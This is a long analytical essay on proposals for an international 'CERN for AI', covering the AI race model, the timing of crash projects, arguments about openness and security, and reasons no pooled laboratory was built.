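Some AI safety scholars cited OpenAI's 2018 charter as a good example of cooperation between companies. In it, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. This would be a merger without governments or a treaty, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve its help.

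### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the formal argument for merging competitors. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and describes each team with three numbers.

Capability, *c*, measures how good a team is at building AI. It is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses its own safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

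A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, the safety level at which nobody gains by changing course is

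*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 1 and enmity is 1. Each team chooses a safety level of 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

Both teams stop at a safety level of 0.50 because neither gains by going lower. If one team cuts its level to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, because its AI works half the time and it places no value on its rival's success, so the gain is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to fail, a loss of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 that cancels the gain. At a safety level of 0.8, the same cut would gain 0.008 and lose only 0.005, so both teams would keep cutting.

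If the two teams merge, the combined team has no competitor and gains nothing by taking risks, so it chooses total safety, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero.

The example also shows why a promise to be careful may not be enough. In the race, each team has a half chance of winning and its AI has a half chance of working, so each team's expected value is 0.25. If both teams promised total safety and kept their word, each would expect 0.5. But if only one kept its word, the other could secretly lower its safety level to 0.8, win 68% of the time and expect about 0.54. Each would therefore be tempted to cheat, although both are much better off if neither does. A merger would remove the temptation, and so would an agreement that each team could reliably check.

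The table applies the formula to different numbers of teams, with a maximum capability of 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

### Which assumptions matter

The single team is perfectly safe because the model defines a safety level of 1 as perfectly safe. A real project could take every precaution it knew and still fail. Suppose a safety level of 1 still left a 20% chance of disaster. The two teams would still choose a safety level of 0.5, for a total risk of 60%, while the merged team would have a risk of 20%. Merging would still help a lot, but the remaining risk would raise the serious question of whether anyone should build the AI at all, which the model does not address.

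The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted this. Customers may prefer companies with safer products, many AI researchers care about safety for its own sake, and some kinds of AI may need to be safe to work well with people at all. Where safety and capability go together, competition can improve both. They often do in today's products, since a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is also a worse product. This is less clear for a system whose first serious failure might be catastrophic, because customers would have no earlier failures to learn from.

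The model also assumes that the merged team behaves like one team. American and Chinese engineers in the same building might still want their own country to control the result, and each side might work faster in secret. In that case the race would continue inside the joint project. The model does not address how to share control, which is the hardest part of any real agreement.

Reducing enmity can work as well as merging the teams. In the table, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 take no risks, so they don't need a joint project. Armstrong and colleagues listed joint projects as one way to reduce enmity, along with building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. The risk also falls when skill matters more than cutting corners. If the maximum capability in the worked example were 2 instead of 1, both teams would choose total safety even at an enmity of 1.

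Their most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. In the worked example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, or if all of them know everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that can see a close rival behind it. This complicates proposals for governments to prepare for a merger by comparing their progress. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy replied that the problem arises only when countries are trying to dominate each other, and would disappear in an open joint effort. That is reasonable once the merger is complete, but the teams would still be rivals during the negotiations.

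Fewer teams are generally safer, but adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field makes it more likely that a strong and careful team wins. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, the formula gives a risk of 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. The effect is small, and a single team is still safer than two or five.

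The percentages are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts. Duettmann and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 45 AGI projects worldwide. Putting 45 teams into the worked example gives a 98% chance of disaster, but few of those projects were serious contenders, and many shared staff or worked together.

### Rivals outside the project

A real joint project would probably leave somebody out. In the table, at an enmity of 1, merging four of the five teams leaves two competitors and reduces the risk from 80% to 50%, while merging all five eliminates it. In this model, a project that includes most of the world's AI developers is useful, but at this level of enmity it provides less than half the benefit of one that includes everybody.

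A merger that leaves a team out can even increase the risk. If three teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 33%. If two of them merge, the third sees this as an alliance against it, and enmity rises to 1, the risk is 50%. This is a serious problem for a project limited to democracies, because excluding China would make the project easier to agree on but could also make the remaining race more hostile.

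The effect also depends on who merges. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. It takes just enough risk that the runner-up would have to be too reckless for overtaking it to be worthwhile. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is 1, the leader is 0.3 ahead, so its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

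If the first two teams merge and are no more capable than the leader was alone, their lead over the third team is 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. But if the two weaker teams merge and together reach 0.8, the leader is only 0.1 ahead and the risk rises to 90%. A laboratory that helped European or mid-sized countries catch up with the leading companies could raise the risk in this way. It might be worth building for other reasons, but the race model isn't an argument for it.

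Dafoe thought it plausible that a smaller, close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, but said the claim still needed testing. He also asked whether one side could end a race by forming a "winning or encompassing coalition". In the model, an encompassing coalition removes the reason to take risks, whereas a winning one becomes careful only when its lead is large enough.

### When a crash project would make sense

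Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell when AGI was one "Manhattan Project" away. They were thinking mainly of a single country trying to build AGI first, but a joint project would face the same question, because governments that merged their efforts would still need something useful to spend the money on.

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each used about 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of GDP in 2020 would have been about $80 billion, at least 40 times the annual cost of ITER and five to seven times the annual cost of the space station that Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy took as their model.

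Such a budget only helps if people know how to divide up the work. Levin and Maas used the term "surface area" for how much of a problem many people can work on at once. They argued that the United States could have spent 4% or even 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was missing. Ten years later, scientists had divided the problem into tasks that a government could each give to a large team, such as separating isotopes, working with new metals and designing explosive lenses.

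They called the equivalent period for AGI a "runway". It begins when researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and a huge engineering effort could finish the job within several years. They considered three possibilities:

- The field has not reached the runway and still needs basic research. They thought this was most likely in 2020.
- The field is already on it, and AGI mainly requires larger models with more data and compute.
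- There is no runway, because one unexpected discovery will suddenly make AGI possible with existing machines.

To tell these apart, they proposed looking for a clear list of sub-problems and reliable estimates of how performance improves with compute, data and training time. Spending also helps more when progress depends on equipment rather than rare insights, when several approaches can run in parallel, and when experiments are quick. They also recommended watching what well-informed people do. If a laboratory suddenly seeks and attracts far more money, it has probably found a way to use the money.

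Governments can fund AGI projects too early. DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a programme that pursued something like AGI, long before anyone knew how to build it. A joint project that started too early would waste more money and might discredit the idea of cooperation.

In 2020, Levin and Maas were reassured that no AI laboratory had a budget of even several billion dollars a year, and they thought a full sprint to AGI would effectively be beyond the private sector. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, or $125 billion a year. The money may not all be spent, and the announcement does not prove that spending alone will produce AGI. But Levin and Maas considered this kind of behaviour a warning sign, and it came from companies instead of states.

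Levin and Maas also explained why cooperation might collapse just when it mattered most. While AGI seems distant, a state gains little by breaking an agreement, so it gives up little by supporting international cooperation. Once the path to AGI is clear, each state knows that its rivals could also race to build it. It may then start first out of fear, even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. Governments might therefore agree to a joint project while money can't yet achieve much, but refuse once it can.

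One way around this is to set up a small institution early, with binding rules for what happens if the prospects suddenly improve. Dafoe argued more generally that, while the stakes are still low, people should adopt the governance principles they will need later. CERN's founders also began with a cheap provisional body, but they didn't have to worry that its members would leave to build an accelerator that gave them power over the rest. None of these researchers worked out what would keep a member in a joint AGI project once it thought it could win alone.

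### Objections to a single project

A body with the only AGI in the world might have more power than any government. Dafoe listed "robust totalitarianism" as one of four catastrophic risks of advanced AI, because surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could let a leader rule without the support of the public or even the army. He pointed to safeguards countries already use against abuses of power, including elections, independent courts, divided powers and protected rights, but left open how to apply them to an international AI developer.

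Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy relied on their treaty to distribute the benefits equally, but they also discussed a mathematical result by Andrew Critch that complicates this. Critch considered two parties who build a machine together but have different beliefs about the world. The machine's most efficient policy gradually gives more weight to the wishes of whichever party's beliefs turn out to be more accurate. Equal partners can therefore end up with unequal influence, and one could try to gain more influence by giving the other false information.

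The best reply to the worry that a joint project would concentrate power is that a race could concentrate it just as much, in the hands of a winner who had signed no treaty. This is a good argument if only one team can win. If several companies or countries would reach AGI at about the same time, competition would spread power more widely than an official monopoly would.

A single project could also make a fatal mistake. One reader in the *Superintelligence* group, a software developer, thought that a large international team would probably produce late, expensive and badly designed software. He preferred a small core team with outside groups checking its work, and cited the American space shuttle programme, which had used a similar method to write very reliable code. Other parts of the programme were less careful. Before the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the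 risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy mentioned this disagreement as a warning about companies, but it applies to a joint project as well, because NASA took too much risk even without a competitor.

Outside reviewers who could delay a release would make such errors less likely. Trying several approaches at once would help if one failed, as it did when the Manhattan Project tried several ways of making bomb material. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy likewise wanted several layers of protection in case one failed. A true monopoly could accept the added expense and delay, but a project with outside rivals might not be able to.

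It is uncertain whether a joint project would slow AI development. Bostrom expected it to, because its members would have less reason to hurry. But it would also bring together the best researchers and the largest budgets, which Levin and Maas argued could let governments shorten more than a decade of work to a few years. The outcome would depend on whether members chose to wait once they were no longer competing. Finance ministers who had spent tens of billions of dollars would want results, and announcing the project might persuade outsiders that AGI was close enough to be worth racing for. Brundage added that a highly secretive international effort makes less sense if building AI turns out to be long, incremental work.

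Theft could undo a joint AGI project. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy noted that AGI would be much easier to copy than earlier powerful technologies. A thief with stolen bomb plans still needed uranium and factories, but one who copied an AI system would mainly need computers to run it. They called for research on combining joint development with confinement, which means running an AI in a closed environment that it cannot easily leave and others cannot easily take it from.

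Duettmann and colleagues considered most existing computer systems impossible to secure, because attackers can exploit flaws in the hardware, the operating system or the supply chain that delivers the machines. They recommended seL4, a small operating system core with a mathematical proof of its security, but warned that the proof depends on assumptions about the hardware. They thought no attempt at coordination could succeed if it ignored cyberattacks.

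Adding members also increases the number of people who could leak the project's work. Klaus Fuchs, one of the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Strictly isolating the project would reduce this risk but make it harder for governments to check that it was serving them fairly. In the race model, theft is dangerous even if nobody uses the stolen system directly, because it shrinks the leader's lead and leaves it less room to be careful.

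### Why they rarely campaigned for it

Most of these researchers wanted to understand the problem before recommending a solution, and it would have been odd for them to campaign for a monopoly on AGI while still asking how to keep a dictator from capturing it. Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who were deciding what to study, and deliberately gave no strong advice about priorities. He said that ideal institutions were the least developed part of his agenda, both in his text and in the field.

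Safety scholars also had no obvious audience, because few officials in 2018 thought about AGI at all. Duettmann and colleagues cite a 2017 study for the US Defense Department that found it was too early to decide what the government should do about AGI, and report that most Chinese AI researchers thought AGI was too distant for its particular risks to be discussed. Safety scholars could offer only protection against a danger that most governments did not yet believe in, while the ELLIS and CLAIRE researchers could ask ministers for laboratories where they and their colleagues would work the following year.

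Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's proposal included no budget, site or voting rules and named no governments that might go first. They ended by hoping that others would investigate their ideas "with concrete application in mind".

Campaigning for a joint project might also have been risky, because advocates would have had to convince governments that AGI was achievable and would give its owner enormous power. A government that believed them might decide to build AGI alone. Dafoe asked what could start or intensify an AI race, and one of his examples was something like the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and helped to start the American programme. Levin and Maas worried that even a public method for judging how close AGI was could be dangerous, but they thought it would be worse for governments to look for the answer in secret.

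## Safety, competitiveness and openness as stated aims

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted a joint laboratory to prevent a race for AGI, while the ELLIS researchers wanted one to keep scientists from leaving Europe. A government could support one aim and oppose the other.

Most proposals had several aims, which the table ranks. The first is to solve the main problem that the proponents describe at the start of the proposal. The second is the main purpose of the laboratory's work or, if that is the same as the first, the next purpose they give. Quotation marks show the proponents' own words, and a dash means that they did not specify.

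The table includes one new proposal. In *Glaskugel der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The Crystal Ball of Artificial Intelligence"), the German physicist and writer Timo Daum (2018) called for a laboratory that would take AI out of private ownership.

| Proposal | Members | Site | Permanent researchers | Budget | Publication | First aim | Second aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2017 | International | — | — | — | Results shared with the world | A "new A.I. paradigm" | AI as "a public good" |
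| ELLIS, 2018 | European states and neighbours | A lab in each country | Yes | €100 million per lab, plus up to €30 million a year | Open, with exceptions for part-time fellows | "Competitiveness of Europe" | "Free basic research" |
| CLAIRE, 2018 | European states | Central hub and regional centres | No, visitors only | About €1 billion a year | Datasets open to European researchers | "For Europe to stay competitive" | "Human-centred AI" |
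| NITI Aayog, 2018 | Worldwide, with companies | "Nowhere and everywhere" | — | — | — | Advancing AI "for the good of humanity" | Explainable, private and ethical AI |
| Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018 | All UN members | — | — | — | — | Preventing an AGI race | AGI as a public good |
| Daum, 2018 | — | — | — | — | Data and knowledge available to all | Public ownership | Public debate about the uses of AI |
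| Fischer and Wenger, 2019 | Any state | Switzerland, with possible branches | Yes | — | Results for members | Less danger from a race between a few powers | "Responsible, inclusive and peaceful" AI |
| European Commission, 2020 | EU states | One centre, later a network | — | — | — | Scale to "compete with the leading institutes" | Coordinating Europe's centres |
| NSCAI, 2021 | The United States and like-minded states | United States | Yes, with visitors | $12 million a year (US share) | Mostly open in Stanford's version | Countering authoritarian rivals | AI that protects privacy and serves democratic values |

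Membership predicts a plan's first aim very well. The four plans for Europe or for American allies all start from a complaint about rivals, and the other five do not. Those four also include the only three plans with a price. This makes sense because people who complain that competitors spend more already have a figure to aim at, while nobody knows what preventing a race should cost. But the sample is small, and three of the four plans came out of the same European debate.

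Kersting is an exception to the pattern. He wanted a European organisation, but he began his column with Konrad Zuse, the Berlin engineer who presented an early computer in 1941 and dreamed of building a mechanical brain. He then gave the laboratory the scientific goal of finding the laws of intelligent behaviour.

The ranking also depends on putting the diagnosis ahead of the laboratory's work. If that order were reversed, the first aim would be basic research for ELLIS, human-centred AI for CLAIRE and AI that protects privacy for NSCAI. Competitiveness was a reason to fund a laboratory, but it gave researchers little guidance on what to study.

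CLAIRE's founders tried to make the two aims support each other. In their 2018 memo, they described the American and Chinese approaches to AI as "two extreme and flawed models" and saw a chance for Europe to find a middle way, with ethical AI as its strength. The argument works if customers prefer such systems, but it doesn't address what Europe should do when a less careful competitor sells more. Hoos and Irgens still relied on competition in 2026, when, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, they argued that a European centre could restore the continent's technological sovereignty.

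### Four meanings of safety

Many of the proposals promised safer AI, but their supporters meant at least four different things by it.

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean reliability, which Slusallek wanted to test in self-driving cars. Fischer and Wenger's concern about robustness is also about reliability, as is most of the work in the European Commission's 2021 call for a network on safe AI.

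CLAIRE and NITI Aayog were more interested in systems that treat people fairly and can explain their decisions. Hoos and colleagues listed bias, inequity, manipulation, invasion of privacy and job loss as dangers of AI, and wanted it to add to human abilities instead of replacing them. In I/O Magazine (2018), CLAIRE's supporters emphasised fairness, accuracy, confidentiality and transparency. Most of the topics NITI Aayog suggested for its laboratory were of this kind.

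For Fischer and Wenger, safety also meant preventing a race between states, which is a problem with governments more than with machines. Hill reached the same concern indirectly. He opened with Stephen Hawking's fear that AI might develop a will in conflict with ours, then turned to "another danger", that people would fail to use AI's full potential. By the end of the essay he had dropped Hawking's fear and was offering the laboratory as an alternative to an arms race.

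That fear is close to what AI safety scholars mean by control. In 2017, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* defined the control problem as how to design very advanced AI systems that do what their designers intend. Only Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy built a proposal around AGI and its dangers. Others mentioned AGI mainly as something to achieve. ELLIS defended its focus on machine learning partly by calling the field the best chance of approaching "human-level general intelligence". NITI Aayog listed general AI first among its topics and cited OpenAI's mission to find a safe path to it as a start. Neither organisation proposed a research programme on controlling AGI.

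These differences matter because success in one sense can leave the other problems unsolved or make them worse. A reliable missile guidance system can still intensify an arms race. A bank's lending software can be fair and explain every decision without showing anyone how to control a machine more capable than its designers.

The aims also affect which countries have to join. A European laboratory could work out why image recognition fails in fog without the United States or China, but ending a race between those two countries would require their cooperation.

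### Three meanings of openness

Openness most often meant publishing results. Hill quoted Slusallek's view that new capabilities should not be "locked behind closed doors" and that data should be open where possible. For Fischer and Wenger, openness also meant letting any state join. Others wanted public ownership. In the op-ed that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, Marcus hoped AI would be a public good "rather than the property of a privileged few".

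A laboratory can have one kind of openness without the others. CERN publishes its results but gives votes only to member states. ELLIS would also have published its results, but it would have let its scientists start private companies based on their inventions. The isolated project that Bostrom imagined in *Superintelligence* could have belonged to all humanity while publishing nothing.

Daum made the clearest case for public ownership, in a paper for Germany's left-wing Rosa Luxemburg Foundation. He began with how platform companies make money. They collect data on what people do, use it to train algorithms, and sell the predictions or use them to improve their services. Better services attract more users, who produce more data. One of his examples was Netflix, which at the time sorted its programmes into 2,000 categories, tracked the habits of 250 million accounts, and recommended about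 80% of what people watched.

In Daum's view, many of the world's best scientists were using its largest datasets mainly to predict what people would buy next. He compared AI to the assembly line, which made factories more efficient and gave their owners more power over workers.

Daum wanted a CERN for AI that would be public, transparent and free of private commercial interests. He knew that others wanted one so that Europe could keep up with American and Chinese companies, but he drew on the example of the World Wide Web, which researchers invented at CERN and whose basic technologies they left in the public domain. His laboratory would be organised like a public library. It would give everyone access to the platforms, their data and the knowledge built on them, and people would debate there what algorithms should be for. He thought more competition and transparency would not be enough,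 because the companies would still own everything.

Daum proposed a CERN for AI again in a 2019 book, *The Artificial Intelligence of Capital*. In a talk on the same theme, *A CERN for Artificial Intelligence*, he urged his audience to take CERN's form as a public institution seriously.

Daum was right that ownership is a separate question from publication, as his own history of the web shows. The early web was open and seemed to remove middlemen, yet Google and Facebook built dominant private businesses on it. A laboratory that published every algorithm could help the same companies.

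Daum's solution is much weaker. CERN could give the web away because it owned the software, but his laboratory would need data that belonged to other people. Governments would have to buy the data, force companies to share it or take over the companies, and he did not choose between these options. Much of the data is also personal, and few people would want their viewing history or private messages made available to anyone.

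CLAIRE later moved slightly toward his position by calling for "publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure". This is much easier to achieve, because a government can buy computers without taking anyone's data.

### Where the aims conflict

A laboratory that publishes everything shares its results with its rivals. The ELLIS researchers could accept this because they expected Europe to benefit mainly from the people it trained and kept. A government that wants a lasting technical lead has more reason to object to full publication.

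Secrecy would deter some of the laboratory's best potential recruits, as it would have at MAIRI. Bostrom thought the chance to publish mattered most to the most talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from a reputation. A secret laboratory would have to make up for this with higher pay or better computers, and companies were already offering both.

A laboratory meant to give one region an advantage also gives outsiders a reason to build their own. Hoos and colleagues, for example, thought Europe needed one partly because of other countries' programmes, including China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A European programme could have had the same effect elsewhere.

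Competition also makes governments less willing to share, as Fischer and Wenger warned in Diplomatic Courier's *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*. They hoped a neutral hub would counter this, but its members would have been governments under the same pressure.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom mostly used "openness" to mean releasing code promptly and publishing ideas freely. He expected this to do good in the short term because more people could use existing methods at little cost, but he thought the effect would be small since researchers already published so much.

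Over a somewhat longer period, openness affects how much people invest in research. A rule requiring every company to publish could reduce investment by making new ideas less profitable. A single laboratory that chooses to publish avoids most of this problem, and Bostrom thought it would probably speed up progress, especially in theoretical work. A pooled, taxpayer-funded laboratory fits the second case well. He also mentioned an economic model in which, under some assumptions, free inventions discourage so much commercial research that growth slows.

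Bostrom's main worry was about the long term. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be closer together, so the leader has less room to be careful, as in the race model. He imagined a finished AI that needed six more months of work to make it controllable. In a close race, a team that took the extra time might lose to one that didn't. The same could happen if the safe version of a system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

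A pooled laboratory that published its methods would bring more competitors close to the front in this way, but it would help some much more than others. Once algorithms are public, the remaining advantages are data and compute. In 2017 Bostrom considered computing power fairly widely distributed, but the data centres that train leading models no longer are. The companies that own them could use a published algorithm on a larger scale than the laboratory that discovered it.

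Openness also reduces the benefit of pooling people. Bostrom showed this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, the chance that a group of *n* researchers has found a particular idea is

*q* = 1 − exp(−*r* × *n* × *y*),

and its chance of having found all of them is *q* multiplied by itself *k* times.

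Suppose *r* × *y* is 0.1 and the AI needs three ideas. A lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding each idea and less than a 0.1% chance of finding all three. A group of ten has a 63% chance of finding each and a 25% chance of finding all three, so it is almost 300 times as likely to succeed. But if other people have already published two of the ideas, the group is less than seven times as likely as a lone researcher to find the last one. Countries that pool their researchers to get ahead therefore have a reason to keep intermediate results secret, while those that want the benefits to spread should publish them.

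Bostrom also saw long-term advantages in openness. Outsiders can check a project for dangers that its own staff overlook. He thought this would help safety more than capability, because it is easier to fool yourself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Openness would also make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI.

Openness might even reduce the pressure to race, as lower enmity would, because developers who expect to share the benefits have less to fear from losing. But Bostrom pointed out that a policy of openness is not a credible promise if the developer can reverse it. OpenAI made openness part of its brand when it started, then released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing the model's size or how it was trained.

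A treaty could make a promise to publish more believable, which is one of the better arguments for an international laboratory over a company. CERN's director cannot stop publishing because a competitor is catching up. However, CERN's convention lets member states withhold information for security reasons, and governments would probably use a similar exception much more often for AI than for particle physics.

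Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and governance. He was more doubtful about sharing code and scientific ideas, though he thought early openness about these might do little harm, because the information would have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous. This argument was stronger for a laboratory starting in 2017 than for one starting now, because AI systems are now far more capable. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers disagreed about how much to share, and that many feared concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

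### Sharing only the safe part

A pooled laboratory could try to publish its basic and safety research and keep dangerous work private. This is a sensible starting point, but both kinds of published research are riskier than they sound.

A laboratory can refuse to publish the code for an autonomous weapon, as Bostrom suggested. Deciding what to withhold is harder for basic research such as MAIRI's, because hospitals and armies can use the same method.

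Safety research can also make AI more capable. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI using people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, so that machines could be given goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to turn its language models into ChatGPT. The research made chatbots more helpful and better at refusing some harmful requests, but it also helped to start the commercial race of 2023. A committee reviewing the paper in 2017 would probably have approved it as safety work, and it is still hard to say whether that would have been a mistake.

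A laboratory can restrict access to a trained model or a working cyberattack while publishing its accident reports, most of its test results and the rules for who controls the system. Later proposals moved in this direction. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, called for merging the leading AI efforts into one project that would be both "highly secure" and "transparent". The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* lists security and benefit-sharing among the most important features of a European laboratory. Security and transparency are compatible if outsiders can inspect the project's plans and safety record without being able to copy its models.

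Members would still have to agree on who decides what is dangerous. A government that wanted to protect its companies could call a commercially valuable result a security risk, and other members might not be able to tell whether the claim was true. Independent reviewers following rules written in advance would help, but they would need to see the secret work.

Staffing would have made secrecy harder still. Visitors to CLAIRE's hub, for example, would have taken what they learned back to their own universities and companies. To keep anything secret for long, the hub would have needed a closed section with permanent staff, and the members would have had to decide how much of the hub's computing power that section could use.

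## Why no laboratory was built

Most governments never formally considered a pooled AI laboratory, so they left little record of why they did not build one. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from what they funded instead and what they did after 2022, when some of the original obstacles had shrunk.

### A field without an accelerator

AI researchers in 2017 had no equivalent of the machine that CERN's founders had asked for, and Stuart Russell saw no need for immense spending on equipment. Physicists could not do their experiments without CERN, but a machine learning professor could have kept publishing without joining CLAIRE's hub, despite missing the contact with colleagues and the use of a bigger computer.

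European governments did pool money in these years to buy supercomputers. In 2018 they set up EuroHPC, a joint body that still buys them. All its working machines are on the November 2026 list of the world's 500 fastest, and one of them, JUPITER, is in the top ten, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

However, countries can found a laboratory without a central machine. EMBL spends two-thirds of its budget on staff, and its members still signed a treaty to found it. They took about 12 years to go from the first discussions in 1962 to a working laboratory, which makes it less surprising that no AI laboratory was built in the five years from 2017 to 2022.

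If the lack of a machine was the main obstacle, governments should have become more interested in a joint laboratory as training grew more expensive. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues (2024) estimated in *CERN for AI*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), that the largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010. OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, compared with an estimated $12 million for GPT-3 three years earlier.

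Interest in a CERN for AI picked up in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CLAIRE's list of articles and reports that discuss the idea has 26 entries, of which 11 date from June to October 2023 and none from 2021 or 2022. This is only a rough measure of interest, because CLAIRE chose the entries itself.

AI research now uses very expensive data centres, but no international laboratory was built, probably because a data centre is not much like an accelerator. Researchers can use one remotely, so they don't need to share a laboratory. Its chips last about four years, whereas physicists use a collider for decades. Governments can also rent AI chips from companies by the hour, which they can't do with colliders.

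### Companies' hold on talent, data and compute

A government might also have decided that a public laboratory would be unable to compete with Google. The gap in computing power later became very large. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's eight supercomputers in 2024. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year, 56 times as many, and more of its chips were new. Juijn and colleagues also reported that companies such as Google DeepMind offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares.

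But this explanation does not fit the timing well. Governments first had a chance to fund ELLIS or CLAIRE in 2018, when the companies' lead was much smaller. CLAIRE would have cost about €1 billion a year, which would have been a large sum in AI research at the time.

The companies' strength was also the main argument for a laboratory. European governments had backed Airbus when American firms dominated the airliner market, so a strong foreign industry does not always deter them. The companies did not fight the plans either, since Amazon, Facebook and Google all supported ELLIS.

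Europe also had AI researchers to hire. According to Juijn and colleagues, 71% of those who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, and just over 13% leave for the United States. Those who leave may well include many of the best, but money and good jobs could have reduced this recruitment problem. Corporate dominance explains why a laboratory would have struggled to catch up and why building one gets more expensive every year that governments wait, but it is a much less convincing explanation for why they didn't try in 2018.

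### National strategies and the choice of a site

Governments had money for AI but mostly spent it at home. In March 2018 France announced €1.5 billion for AI over about five years, and that November Germany promised €3 billion by 2025. Just over half of Germany's money could have paid for six full-size ELLIS labs for a decade.

France and Germany considered a small joint laboratory of their own. The coalition agreement that Germany's governing parties signed in March 2018 promised to build a public AI centre with France. Although the two countries had the money and a long history of joint projects, the plan had become a research network by the time the German government published its AI strategy eight months later. The government called this network a "virtual centre".

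There is less evidence that the choice of site was an obstacle. Times Higher Education and some of the Commission's experts mentioned fears about it, but these were predictions, not governments' stated positions. Governments normally argue about a site after they have decided to build something, and they never reached that stage. Competition over a site also need not prevent a project, since CERN's founders chose from four candidate cities.

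People who expect a dispute over where to put a laboratory may never propose one. When European governments build facilities together, they also tend to spread them across countries. The eight EuroHPC supercomputers that Juijn and colleagues counted were in eight different countries.

### Grants as a cheaper answer

The European Commission could fund networks from a research budget that member states had already approved, but a permanent laboratory would probably have needed new money from governments.

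The grants may not have satisfied the scientists, since CLAIRE's leaders kept asking for a hub and the ELLIS researchers kept looking for money for institutes. But the grants gave people on both sides joint projects to run and something to lose if they quarrelled with the Commission. They also let the Commission say that it was already dealing with fragmentation.

This explanation applies only to Europe. The United States funded neither MAIRI nor a network to placate its supporters. The Indian government put its money into a domestic programme. The availability of grants therefore affected the form of European cooperation, but a government that badly wanted a laboratory could have built one anyway.

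### Dual-use technology and rivalry with China

AI is a dual-use technology, and governments began to treat it as one while these proposals were circulating. In November 2018 the US Commerce Department listed AI among the emerging technologies whose export it might restrict. In January 2020 it began to require licences to export certain AI software for satellite image analysis to any country except Canada. China added some speech and recommendation technology to its export control list that August. In October 2022 the United States cut China off from the most advanced AI chips.

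American rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export, even if both people are in the United States. This could have caused MAIRI a lot of trouble, but the rules generally exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish, and most of the proposed laboratories planned to publish nearly everything. Export controls would therefore have affected their equipment and any secret projects much more than their ordinary work.

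A neutral laboratory could have had trouble buying AI chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 allies buy them freely while capping sales to most other countries. Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members were not among the 18. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect, but a hub near Zurich would have spent several months not knowing how many chips it could buy.

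Almost all of this came too late to explain what happened to ELLIS and CLAIRE in 2018, and neither plan needed China as a member. Rivalry also gave governments a reason to pool resources. The American commission that proposed MAIRI relied on that argument, but Congress did not act on the proposal.

Rivalry between the United States and China is enough to explain why no laboratory was built with both as members. CERN's founders had avoided military secrets by choosing a branch of physics far removed from nuclear weapons. Advocates of an AI laboratory could have looked for a similar branch, such as medical AI, but most wanted to work on the general methods that armies also use.

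### No government as sponsor

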